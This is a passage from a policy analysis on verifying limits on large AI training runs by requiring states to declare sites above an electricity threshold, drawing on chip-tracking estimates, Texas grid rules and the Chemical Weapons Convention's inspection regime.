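If a bitcoin mine's entry read "computing, 100 MW", the operator could replace every machine with AI chips without making the entry false. Bitcoin miners use specialized chips that cannot train AI models, so the operator should report the type of equipment as well as its power. It should also give notice before the first AI chips arrive, even if most of the building continues to mine, because a conversion can proceed in stages. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US estimates of up to 500 MW for a single mine,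 slightly more than Hawesville.

The hardest case is a site that changes use and changes back between annual declarations. Suppose a state reports a smelter in January, fills part of it with 100,000 H100s in March, completes a 10²⁷ FLOP run by the end of July and removes the chips in August. The next January, it can again report a smelter with no computing equipment. The state would have broken the rule by failing to give notice, but inspectors might never learn of it. If they visited each site at random times, once every five years on average, they would have about a 10% chance of visiting during those six months. Updates every 90 days would shorten the gap and force the state to lie in at least one entry, though only a visit or a leak would expose the lie. If the state cut aluminum production to make room for the chips, the annual energy figure would not help much.

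A 10% risk might still deter a government that expected severe consequences, especially since hundreds of workers might notice the change. That risk would not be enough for a rival that wanted near certainty.

### If states already track chips

Tracking AI chips may seem better than making smelters and other large electricity users declare themselves. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a supervised data center, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. The work would fall on a few chip companies instead of thousands of mills and mines. Chip tracking also works better when an agreement forbids small clusters, because it follows each chip, while a list of sites omits those that use less electricity than its threshold.

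This would be close to decisive if the agreement began before anyone had made many chips. But companies have already made more than 20 million leading AI chips, and Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced all but 4.5 million of them to an owning company. Of those 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are attributed to China without a named owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even if further research left only a million chips unaccounted for, a tenth of them could carry out a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about four months, assuming each was as fast as an H100. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, so the old chips would still matter even if new ones soon far outnumbered them.

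A site list would help with these chips because they need power wherever they came from. A hundred thousand of them in one place would draw well over 100 MW, and a state would have to put them at a site it had declared, falsely described or left off the list. The problem should also shrink with time, because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, and a hidden stock would wear out if its owner could not replace it. But better algorithms could make the stock more dangerous in the meantime. If they improved threefold a year, the same chips would do the work of nine times as many after two years.

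Chips can also be smuggled or stolen after tracking begins. Smugglers have already moved large numbers into China despite American export controls, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that thefts in transit become more useful as the forbidden cluster gets smaller. A tracking system run by governments should lose far fewer chips than export controls enforced against unwilling buyers, so these losses are a weaker reason for a site list. The list would matter mainly if losses accumulated for years or a government arranged them itself.

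Untracked production is more worrying in a country with its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues note that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading chips is infeasible today and would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. A cheating government might do better to understate the output of a declared factory. If the factory made a million H100-equivalents a year and hid 5% of them, the government would have 50,000 undeclared chips, which would draw 50 to 75 MW. Inspectors stationed in the factory would make this difficult, but states may not agree to host them.

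In all of these cases, the list helps only if the owner concentrates the chips at large sites. A million chips split into clusters of 5,000 would fill 200 sites of about 6 MW each, and a declaration threshold above 6 MW would miss all of them. Running 200 secret sites would involve many more people than running one, and the chips would have to train together over long distances, but neither problem looks insurmountable for a determined government.

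If an agreement banned only very large runs, universal declaration would be a useful second check on chip tracking, mostly in the early years while the old chips still worked. A cheating government would need both uncounted chips and a large, uninspected power supply. If the agreement had limits as low as the MIRI draft's, a thousand missing chips would be enough to violate it, and inspectors would have to find them by other means.

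## Choosing the power threshold and counting the sites it covers

A declaration threshold of 10 MW would miss small clusters, while a threshold of 1 MW would put large hospitals on the list. Negotiators choosing a figure would need to know how much computing a megawatt can support, an amount that rises every year. They would also need a worldwide count of the sites each figure would cover, which nobody seems to have published.

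### What a megawatt can compute

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. At the low estimate of 1 kW per chip, ten thousand of them draw 10 MW and have a combined peak of about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so the table uses half the peak speed. The estimate for the 100-day run described earlier used a third, and the MIRI draft uses roughly the full speed.

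The table also covers Rubin, a newer data-center chip that NVIDIA says is now in full production. Based on the company's specifications, a 100 MW data center would hold about 40,000 Rubin chips, at 2.5 kW for each chip and its share of the rest of the site. Their combined FP16 peak is 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

| Site power | Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
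| 1 MW | 1,000 H100 | 23 days | 6.4 years | 64 years |
| 1 MW | 400 Rubin | 14 days | 4.0 years | 40 years |
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100 | 2.3 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 10 MW | 4,000 Rubin | 1.4 days | 145 days | 4.0 years |
| 50 MW | 50,000 H100 | 11 hours | 47 days | 1.3 years |
| 50 MW | 20,000 Rubin | 7 hours | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100 MW | 100,000 H100 | 6 hours | 23 days | 234 days |
| 100 MW | 40,000 Rubin | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 145 days |

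Even a 1 MW threshold is too high for the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, a site just below 10 MW would need four to six years to reach it, and many of its chips would wear out before then.

Negotiators could also work backwards from the shortest time in which they would let an undeclared site finish a forbidden run. The threshold in watts is then

limit in FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per watt × share of peak achieved × seconds allowed).

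If the time allowed is one year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP gives a threshold of 64 MW with H100s and 40 MW with Rubin chips. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP gives 6.4 MW and 4.0 MW, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP gives 64 kW and 40 kW, which is less than the load of an ordinary medium-sized business.

The site power needed per H100 is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the chips use about 40% of an AI data center's power. At that share, an H100 rated at 700 watts needs 1.75 kW of site power, more than the 1 to 1.5 kW assumed so far. A 10 MW site would then hold about 5,700 H100s and take more than 400 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A verifier should still use the lower figure, because a government that wanted to hide a cluster could choose efficient cooling and servers.

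The way an agreement counts FLOP matters more. Chips can do more operations per second when developers train in formats with fewer bits per number. NVIDIA lists a peak of 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second for the same 100 MW of Rubin chips in formats of 6 to 8 bits, more than four times the FP16 figure. If the agreement counted each of these lower-precision operations as a full one, an undeclared site could reach 10²⁷ FLOP within a year on about 9 MW instead of 40 MW. These are the manufacturer's peak figures, and real runs fall short of them by varying amounts. But an agreement that set a FLOP limit without specifying the format would leave its power threshold uncertain by a factor of four.

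### How a fixed threshold loosens

According to Epoch AI, the power needed to train the leading models has been doubling every year because developers have increased their computing faster than chips have become more efficient. But an agreement forbids training runs above a fixed size, and the power needed for a run of that size falls as chips become more efficient.

At the 1.6-fold annual growth that Scher and Thiergart used, computing per watt rises about tenfold in five years, so a 10 MW threshold would have to fall to about 1 MW to exclude the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimated slower growth, and the group's more recent summary gives roughly the same rate. At 40% a year, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.9 MW. The efficiency of complete AI supercomputers, including everything around the chips,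 grew about 1.34-fold a year up to early 2025, which would bring the threshold to 2.3 MW.

The estimated growth in computing per megawatt from the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026 depends on the number format and on how much site power each H100 needs. In FP16, computing per megawatt rose only 1.6-fold, or about 13% a year, if each H100 needs 1 kW, and about 30% a year if it needs 1.75 kW. In 8-bit formats, in which an H100 works about twice as fast as in FP16, the rise was between 37% and nearly 60% a year. Much of the recent gain has therefore come from number formats with fewer bits.

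If an agreement banned runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and set the power threshold at 10 MW, an undeclared site of Rubin chips would take four years to break the limit today, counting in FP16. If computing per watt grows 40% a year, a site with the latest chips could break the limit within a year in about four years' time. With 1.6-fold annual growth, this would be possible in about three. Under a 50 MW threshold, an undeclared site with 20,000 Rubin chips could already break the limit in 289 days.

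States could address this by scheduling revisions in the agreement, for instance every two years, but any state that benefited from a loose threshold could block a change. Alternatively, they could define the threshold as the power needed to run 10,000 H100-equivalents of the most efficient chip on sale, and have the technical body publish the figure in megawatts. Rubin counts as about four H100s in FP16, so the threshold today would be about 6 MW. If the body instead multiplied operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, Rubin would count as nearly nine H100s and the threshold would be about 3 MW.

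The automatic rule seems better, although it would bring more ordinary factories onto the list each time it lowered the threshold. It would also be stricter than necessary for a country that had only old chips and could not buy the most efficient ones.

### What to measure

A threshold of 10 MW means little until the agreement specifies what has to reach 10 MW. Four measures are available.

| Measure | Idle smelter | Site split among several meters | Mine with its own generators |
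|---|---|---|---|
| Connection capacity | caught | missed unless added up | missed if it has no grid connection |
| Peak demand over the past year | missed | missed unless added up | caught if someone meters the generators |
| Annual energy | missed | missed unless added up | caught if someone meters the generators |
| On-site generation | missed unless it has a power plant | missed unless added up | caught |

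Every utility bills for annual energy, so it is the easiest figure to obtain, but it is a poor basis for the threshold because it can hide a high-power run that lasts less than a year. A government could run 25 MW of Rubin chips for 145 days and use 87,000 MWh, slightly less than a site that draws 10 MW all year. In those 145 days it would complete 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, provided the rest of the site used almost nothing.

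A threshold based on peak demand would catch that run, though only after the fact. Utilities often charge industrial customers for their peak demand, so records usually exist. The threshold would also catch steel mills with electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap in short bursts. A mill that makes a million tonnes of steel a year and uses 500 kWh per tonne averages 57 MW, but its furnace may draw 100 MW while melting.

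Connection capacity is the best single measure because it also catches the idle smelter, but it still needs a definition because grid rules can assign two different numbers to the same site, as they do in Texas. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) describes how a new large site there receives a "Low Power Consumption" figure, the most it may draw from the grid on a firm basis, and a "Maximum Power Consumption" figure, the peak demand it wants. To use more than the lower figure, the operator must either accept instructions to cut its demand or pair the site with its own generation. A site might have 8 MW of firm grid supply and 100 MW of peak demand, and a threshold based on the firm supply would miss it.

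An agreement should therefore count the most power that a site's equipment could use at once from the grid and on-site generators combined. Adding up the capacity of every generator and transformer would overstate this, because many sites keep spares. A data center with a 100 MW connection and 100 MW of emergency diesel generators can run only 100 MW of equipment if its switchgear and cables carry no more. Operators could report each component's capacity and show how they calculated the total.

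Emergency generators should be declared separately. One version of Texas Senate Bill 6 in the Texas Legislature's records would have operators disclose backup generators able to supply at least half of a site's demand, to help protect the grid in an emergency. The bill became the state's 2025 law on large electricity consumers. For an AI agreement, such generators would matter mainly at a site with a small grid connection and a large engine hall. Ten megawatts of diesel generators would burn roughly 60,000 liters of fuel a day, about two tanker trucks. Continuous use would therefore be conspicuous, unless the site used gas engines supplied by pipeline, which need no fuel deliveries.

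Counting on-site generation toward the threshold would also bring in power stations. Public databases list about 35,000 of them worldwide, including many wind and solar farms, and they would swamp the list of declared sites. An agreement could exempt stations that send their power to the grid, as long as the operator declares any large consumer behind the same meter.

That condition matters because companies now build data centers beside power stations. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' rule *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer* covers large consumers that share a site with an existing generator. It implements a section of Senate Bill 6, which requires the station's owner to notify the grid operator before the arrangement begins. The same notice could move a power station from the exempt group to the declared one.

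### Adding up neighboring sites

All four measures miss a split site. Twelve halls of 9 MW in one industrial park draw 108 MW, but with a 10 MW threshold none would have to be declared if each had its own meter and a different named operator. Treating everything behind the same supply as one site, as suggested earlier, catches halls that share a substation but misses them if the utility cooperates by connecting each on a separate line.

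A better rule would add up sites when any of these conditions holds:

- they share a substation, a generator or a private power line;
- they stand on adjoining land and the same company, or its affiliates, controls them;
- a private data link with enough capacity for joint training connects them, however far apart they are.

US air-pollution law has a similar rule. To decide whether a factory is a major source of pollution, regulators add up emissions from adjoining properties that are under common control and in the same industrial group. An AI agreement should drop the industrial-group condition, because its rule has to cover a data hall beside a steel mill.

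Utilities have their own reasons to stop customers splitting their demand. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) lists "aggregated demand clauses" among the tools that utilities, regulators and grid operators use to manage risks from large consumers. These clauses add up the demand of a company and its affiliates across several facilities. The list also includes mandatory registration and checks on how fast a site's demand grows. A rule based only on ownership would be easy to evade, because a government planning a secret cluster could put each hall in the name of an unrelated company. The shared substation and data link would be harder to disguise from a visitor because they are physical.

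A rule that adds up demand can also be too broad. An ordinary substation serves thousands of homes and shops as well as factories, and together they may draw 50 MW. The rule should therefore not add up demand across the public network. In an industrial park with its own private network, the park's operator could declare the total, name every tenant above 1 MW and combine the rest in one line.

The threshold also has to account for expansions. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026) summarizes the draft rule that Texas regulators published in March. The rule would have applied to new connections of 75 MW, to sites reaching 75 MW for the first time, and to sites already at 75 MW that added another 75 MW or more. According to that summary, a site with 80 MW could have added 70 MW without triggering the rule. This may be reasonable for a regulator planning power lines, but a verifier needs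 the site's total after every expansion.

### How many sites each threshold would cover

Published site counts exist for only some of the relevant industries. The table gives worldwide figures except where it names a country. The figures for smelters, steel mills and chip factories are rough estimates based on public industry totals and typical plant sizes.

| Sector | 10 MW or more | 50 MW or more | 100 MW or more |
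|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 335 to 1,325 in 2023, more now | AI only: at most 600 in late 2025 | AI only: at most 300 in late 2025 |
| Aluminum smelters | about 150 to 250 | nearly all of these | nearly all of these |
| Arc-furnace steel mills | about 500 to 1,100 | probably most | perhaps a few hundred |
| Chip factories | about 200 or more | probably more than half | unknown, at least dozens |
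| Bitcoin mines, US only | at most 137 | at most 137 | at most 102 |
| Mines | no count | no count | no count |
| Chemical plants | no count | no count | no count |

The range for data centers is the 70% confidence interval of a 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Its compilers thought it was probably too low because it missed some company-owned and Chinese facilities, and the number has surely risen since. Epoch AI put the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025. That is enough for at most 300 sites of 100 MW or 600 of 50 MW, and the real numbers are lower because some sites are much larger and others much smaller. Ordinary data centers of the same size would add to the count.

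The number of aluminum smelters is simple to estimate. The world produces a little over 70 million tonnes of aluminum a year, and most smelters make a few hundred thousand tonnes each. A tonne takes about 14 MWh, so a 100 MW smelter makes only about 63,000 tonnes a year. Because few smelters are smaller than that, raising the threshold from 10 to 100 MW would remove hardly any from the list.

Electric arc furnaces make about 540 million tonnes of steel a year. If the average mill makes between half a million and a million tonnes, there are roughly 540 to 1,080 mills. Nearly all would exceed a 10 MW threshold, since even a small furnace draws more than that while melting. The number above 100 MW depends on the size of each furnace's transformer and is much less certain.

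The 137 American bitcoin mines have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, so at most 102 of them could reach 100 MW. Many other countries also have mines, and operators often move their machines to wherever power is cheap, so a worldwide count would soon be out of date. Chip factories are easier to find, but few owners publish the size of their power supply. The largest new factories draw 100 MW or more.

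The two gaps in the table are large. A copper mine that grinds 100,000 tonnes of ore a day at 20 kWh per tonne needs about 83 MW for grinding alone. Many big mines would therefore pass 50 MW, while smaller mines that dig coal or gravel might not pass 10 MW. In the chemical industry, a chlorine plant of modest size, making roughly 35,000 tonnes a year, reaches 10 MW, but many plants that make medicines or paints would never reach it. Paper mills, oil refineries, cement works and plants that separate gases from air would also be on the list, and none of these industries has a worldwide count of sites by electricity demand that a verifier could use as is.

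China's records of large energy users allow a rough estimate of the number of sites above 10 MW worldwide. A national conservation program in 2011–2015 covered about 16,000 companies and institutions, most of which used at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, an average of about 9 MW if all of it was electricity. China uses more than half of the world's industrial electricity, so the rest of the world probably has no more such companies than China, which suggests a ceiling of about 30,000. The number of sites should be lower because many of those companies burn mostly coal or gas, but it could be higher if the threshold counts idle capacity and companies have several sites. Ten thousand seems a reasonable guess for the order of magnitude.

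At 100 MW, the sectors with figures add up to roughly a thousand sites. Mines, chemical plants and the omitted industries might double or triple that. An inspectorate the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which covers about 1,300 facilities, could therefore visit most sites on a 100 MW list regularly, but would have to sample the sites on a 10 MW list.

Still, 10 MW is the better choice for an agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A site just below 100 MW could break that limit in less than five months, and the list is meant to identify such sites. The extra entries would mean some more paperwork for operators and utilities, and inspectors could visit the larger sites more often. For a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, negotiators would need a threshold of about 4 MW, and the list might grow to several tens of thousands of entries. The case for universal declaration would then be much weaker,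 because each site is a small factory and inspectors would visit few of them in any year.

### Registers that governments already keep

Many states already require large energy users to report, so an AI agreement could build on existing registers. But those registers were built to save energy or plan power lines, and none matches the list the agreement would need. The third column of the table converts each threshold into a constant electrical load, assuming the user consumes only electricity.

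| Register | Threshold | Constant load | Number of entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, key energy-using units | 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, or 5,000 if the authorities designate the unit | about 9 MW, or 4 MW if officials count the coal burned to make the power | about 16,000 in a 2011–2015 program; current number unclear |
| EU, energy management duty | 85 terajoules a year | 2.7 MW | unclear |
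| EU, data center reporting | 500 kW of installed computing equipment | 0.5 MW | unclear |
| Japan, designated businesses | 1,500 kiloliters of crude oil equivalent a year | about 0.8 MW | about 12,000 |
| Texas, connection rules | 75 MW, new or expanded sites only | 75 MW | unclear |

China's Energy Conservation Law requires key energy-using units to report their energy use to the authorities every year. The threshold is close to 10 MW, so these reports are the nearest thing to a ready-made list of large consumers in a country that an AI agreement would have to include. But each unit is usually a legal entity, and the energy figure combines coal, gas and electricity. A steel company with three plants may file one report, and a smelter will drop below the threshold once it stops operating.

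The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, covers whole enterprises too. Those that use more than 85 terajoules a year, averaged over three years, must run a certified energy management system, and those above 10 terajoules must have energy audits. The directive's duty to report on individual data centers is closer to what an AI agreement needs, because it concerns named sites and their installed power. But it covers only buildings that their owners call data centers, and it exempts those that serve only defense or civil protection, which are the ones a rival government would most want to see.

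Japan's energy conservation law requires a business to report once its combined energy use across all sites passes 1,500 kiloliters of crude oil equivalent. The law also designates individual factories, with a higher class starting at 3,000 kiloliters, or about 1.5 MW of constant electrical load. This makes the law more useful than the Chinese and European rules for finding a particular plant. Its list would include many more sites than a 10 MW threshold needs, but inspectors could filter them by electricity use.

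Texas comes closest in the choice of measure, since its rules are in megawatts and apply to a site. Senate Bill 6 sets a threshold of 75 MW for "the total load at a single site", unless regulators decide that they need a lower one. The law applies only to customers who ask for a new or larger connection, so it doesn't cover a smelter that was connected in 1970 and has not asked for more power. The threshold is also too high for an AI agreement, because a site of Rubin chips just below 75 MW could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 193 days.

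Regulators built the Texas system to handle a surge of applications. In June 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests from large consumers for more than 438 GW, nearly 89% of it for data centers (Texas Energy Report, *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users*, 2026). If each request was for at least 75 MW, there were at most about 5,800. Many of these projects will never be built, and Senate Bill 6 requires applicants to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state so that planners do not count one project twice. By August the queue had reached 474 GW, and the governor paused new data center connections while the state audited it. Regulators adopted the final connection standards in September, after dropping a proposed non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*,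 2026).

According to the Texas Energy Report, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process but may still have to register with the state commission. Texas has a separate register for bitcoin mines above 75 MW that can cut their demand on request.

A government preparing an AI declaration would do best to start with its utilities' connection agreements, which record the capacity of each supply even if the customer draws no power. It could then use the energy registers to find companies with their own generators, and the data center reports to check which sites are already reported as data centers. Where the state owns the utilities, as in China, the government could probably compile a list of large consumers within months. In the United States, thousands of separate utilities hold the agreements, so Congress would have to require them to report the figures to one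 federal office.

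## How the Chemical Weapons Convention declares ordinary chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the nearest working precedent for universal declaration, bans chemical weapons and requires its 193 member states to report much of their civilian chemical industry. Most of the reported sites make ordinary products such as solvents, drug ingredients and fertilizer, but members must report them because a government could use plants like them to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, keeps the list of sites and sends inspectors.

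### Three schedules and a fourth category

The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and for industry. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, including nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as sulfur mustard. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, which a chemist can turn into sulfur mustard in one step. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities but that could also serve as weapons. Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

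The negotiators added a fourth category, the "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), for sites that make ordinary organic chemicals in quantity but nothing on the schedules. Inspectors may visit these sites too, under lighter rules. The table combines the rules in the UK National Authority's guide, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, with the inspections that OPCW (2025) reported for 2024. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day.

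| Category | Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Inspections in 2024 | Inspector-days in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | any declared production | 24 hours | no limit | 11 | 229 |
| Schedule 2 | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 | 755 |
| Schedule 3 | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 | 98 |
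| OCPF | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 | 1,141 |

OCPFs received 137 of the 200 industry inspections but took only about half of the inspectors' time. A visit to one used about 8 inspector-days, compared with 18 at a Schedule 2 site. The OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and lowered the figure to 200 for 2024 and 2025.

### Which plants a state has to declare

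The rules for OCPFs are in Part IX of the treaty's Verification Annex. A state must declare a plant site if either of these statements was true in the previous calendar year:

- the site produced more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals in total;
- at least one plant on the site produced more than 30 tonnes of a single unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine.

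A discrete organic chemical is any identifiable carbon compound except carbon's oxides and sulfides and metal carbonates. The 30-tonne limit is lower because it applies to compounds containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are also found in chemical weapons. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, the nerve agent VX contains phosphorus and sulfur, and mustard contains sulfur. A plant that already handles these elements is closer to making a weapon than one that makes solvents.

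Only chemicals made by reaction have to be declared. A factory that buys active ingredients and mixes them into pesticides or tablets has nothing to declare, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for governments. Polymers are also exempt, but the small molecules that join to form them are not. A company that makes PVC from purchased vinyl chloride may therefore have nothing to declare, while one that makes its own vinyl chloride on the same site has to declare it.

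The treaty exempts sites that make only hydrocarbons or only explosives. A site that makes 300,000 tonnes of ethylene and nothing else is exempt, but if the company adds an ethylene oxide unit of any size, the exemption ends and all the ethylene counts toward the total.

Whether a site must be declared can also depend on how the company divides its buildings. Suppose it makes 120 tonnes of an intermediate chemical and turns it into 110 tonnes of a finished product. If both steps take place in one plant, only the product counts, and the site stays under 200 tonnes. If a second plant on the site carries out the last step, both amounts count, and the site must be declared because its total is 230 tonnes.

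The member states settled several of these counting rules on May 16, 1997, seventeen days after the treaty took effect and less than two weeks before the first members' declarations were due. The drafters of an AI agreement would need to decide similar details, such as whether spare transformers count, and would do better to decide them before the first deadline.

The treaty defines a plant site as one or more plants in the same place under "one operational control", with shared infrastructure such as utilities and laboratories. Two neighboring companies that each make 150 tonnes would both stay off the list, even if they used the same power line and waste plant. A power threshold with the same definition of a site would miss a data center split among nominally separate companies.

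### What the form asks

For each OCPF, Part IX requires the name of the site, its owner or operator, its exact location, its main activities and the approximate number of plants that make organic chemicals. The state gives the total output only as a range: under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or more than 10,000 tonnes. If the site has plants above the 30-tonne limit, the state reports how many there are and an output range for each.

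States describe a site's main activities with product group codes, which the OPCW adapted from an international classification of traded goods. States used to choose codes for the end products a site sold, but they now choose codes for the production that makes the site declarable. This change helps the OPCW recognize sites that should not have been declared.

The form does not cover which chemicals the site makes, how much of each, what equipment it has or what that equipment could make. According to the UK National Authority, inspectors arrive with little or no knowledge of the site's manufacturing processes and learn about them from a company briefing on the first day.

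A state also does not have to announce its plans for an OCPF. If a company starts making a new chemical in January 2026, the site may not appear on the list until March 31, 2027. But for Schedule 2 and 3 sites, states declare the coming year's activities in advance and report any addition at least five days before it begins. Universal declaration would need a rule more like the one for scheduled sites to cover temporary conversions.

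However, the OPCW handbook warns that many of these advance notices arrive late or never. In many cases the OPCW learns of the activity only from the next annual declaration or during an inspection, even though companies usually have no reason to hide it. A duty to give 14 days' notice before AI chips arrive at a steel mill would probably produce many innocent violations too, and inspectors would have to tell them apart from deliberate ones.

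Ownership changes have also caused problems. The handbook recommends that a site keep the same code when it is sold, because otherwise the OPCW may not recognize the site and may send inspectors unnecessarily. The Hawesville smelter was sold as part of its conversion to a data center, so a permanent code would have linked TeraWulf's entry to the smelter's entries.

### Why negotiators included plants that make nothing on the schedules

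Governments negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Their early drafts concentrated on listed chemicals, so a government could have made a weapon in a plant that had never handled a listed chemical and that no declaration mentioned.

Some governments disguised weapons plants as ordinary ones during the negotiations for the Convention. Iraq ran its chemical weapons program near Samarra under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production. In the late 1980s the United States accused Libya of building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, which Libya said was a medicine factory.

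Both disguises were plausible because chemical weapons plants and civilian chemical plants use similar equipment. Many drug and pesticide makers use multipurpose plants, where workers can reconnect the same reactors and pipes to switch products every few weeks. According to the OPCW, member states have also converted 23 of their 97 declared former chemical weapons plants to peaceful use instead of destroying them.

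West Germany and Britain proposed light checks at plants outside the schedules. Several developing countries thought the coverage too broad and feared a burden on industries that had nothing to do with weapons. The 1992 draft, prepared under the German chairman Adolf von Wagner, was a compromise. It still covered these plants, but states would supply little information about them, visits would be short, and inspections would not start until the fourth year after the treaty took effect unless members decided otherwise. The Conference adopted the text in September 1992, and OCPF inspections became possible in spring 2000.

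Governments wary of a site list for AI might ask for a similar delay. They would lose more by waiting than the chemical negotiators did, because a site list for AI is most useful in the first few years.

### How the OPCW chooses sites

The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, choose which OCPFs to inspect by a weighted lottery. Part IX lists three factors: a fair geographical spread, what the Secretariat knows about each site, and proposals from member states. The states have apparently never agreed on how the proposals would work. In practice, according to the UK National Authority, an algorithm estimates each site's risk from its declaration and takes account of when inspectors last visited.

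The treaty limits how often inspectors can come. No OCPF can receive more than two routine inspections a year. For OCPFs and Schedule 3 sites combined, the most inspections that one state can receive in a year is

3 + 5% of its declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower.

The next table applies this formula to states of different sizes. The last column assumes that the OPCW uses the full allowance and gives every site an equal chance of inspection.

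| Declared sites | Most inspections a year | Average years between visits to one site |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 340 | 20 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 250 |

Inspectors therefore visit the smallest share of plants in the countries with the largest industries. Under an AI agreement that copied the formula, China could declare 5,000 large electricity consumers if the world has around 10,000. Inspectors would need 250 years to visit all 5,000.

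The limit also affects smaller states. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) lists every inspection in the United Kingdom since 1997 and how many organizations filed declarations each year. If each organization had one site, the formula would have allowed seven inspections in each of 2015, 2016 and 2019, and six in 2024. The United Kingdom received that many in each of those years, all at OCPFs.

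Worldwide, states have declared somewhat more than 4,000 OCPFs in recent years, nearly all of them open to inspection. The 137 visits in 2024 reached about 3% of them, and at that rate the average site would be visited about once in 30 years. British sites have been visited slightly more often, with 93 visits between 2003 and 2025, or about one per organization every 24 years.

### What happens during a visit

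The OPCW gives the host state at least 120 hours' notice. In Britain, two to four inspectors usually come, with two more if they plan to take samples. Government officials meet them at the airport, check their equipment against an approved list, and take them to the site within 12 hours. The company explains what it makes in a briefing of up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the plants and go through production records, sales invoices and stock counts for the previous year to check the declared output.

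Inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They may work on site for up to 24 hours and have up to another 24 to write a report. If they want samples, the company's staff take them while the inspectors watch. Sampling is uncommon, although one British OCPF inspection included it in 2024 and another in 2025.

The inspectors concentrate on the declared plants. Under Part IX the host may use managed access even there, for instance by covering unrelated equipment. To enter another part of the site to clear up an ambiguity, inspectors must agree with the host on the extent of their access. Britain often lets inspectors see more, including warehouses, workshops, waste treatment areas and disused plants.

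An AI agreement could not adopt this access rule unchanged. At a smelter, the declared activity takes place in the potrooms, where molten metal and strong magnetic fields make the space poorly suited to chips. A hidden cluster would probably be in another building on the same power supply, so a rule that let the host negotiate access to other buildings would shield the places inspectors most needed to see.

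Inspectors record problems at three levels. The mildest, which is common at OCPFs, covers small errors such as a wrong address, product code or number of plants, and the company usually corrects them in its next declaration. A more serious finding, an "issue requiring further attention", might concern an undeclared plant or a badly wrong production figure. The most serious is an "uncertainty", which inspectors can record if the site withholds records or does not give them enough access to confirm that it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. The UK National Authority describes uncertainties as very rare. In Britain, the company may also face prosecution.

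The "uncertainty" is a useful model for AI inspections because it lets inspectors report obstruction as a finding in itself. If a mill refused to let them into one hall, they could record the refusal without having to guess what was inside.

### Late, missing and mistaken declarations

States must update their OCPF lists by the end of March each year. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives their filing dates. Of the 90 states that reported declarable activities for 2024, 69 met the deadline. Fifteen of the 21 late states had OCPF updates to file. Seven of those were no more than eight days late, but Serbia, Myanmar and Indonesia took about four months, and Kuwait filed nearly a year late. For 2025, 66 states with declarable activities met the deadline.

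The United States, China, India, Russia, Germany and Japan filed on time in both years. Most of the delay therefore came from countries with smaller chemical industries, and a delay of a few weeks hardly matters for a list that describes the previous year.

Another 11 states had filed for 2024 to report that they had nothing to declare. The remaining 92 members had filed nothing by the end of March 2026. Most of them presumably have no plants above the thresholds, but a member that ignored its duty to declare would also have filed nothing. An AI agreement could easily avoid this ambiguity by requiring every member to file, including those with no large consumers.

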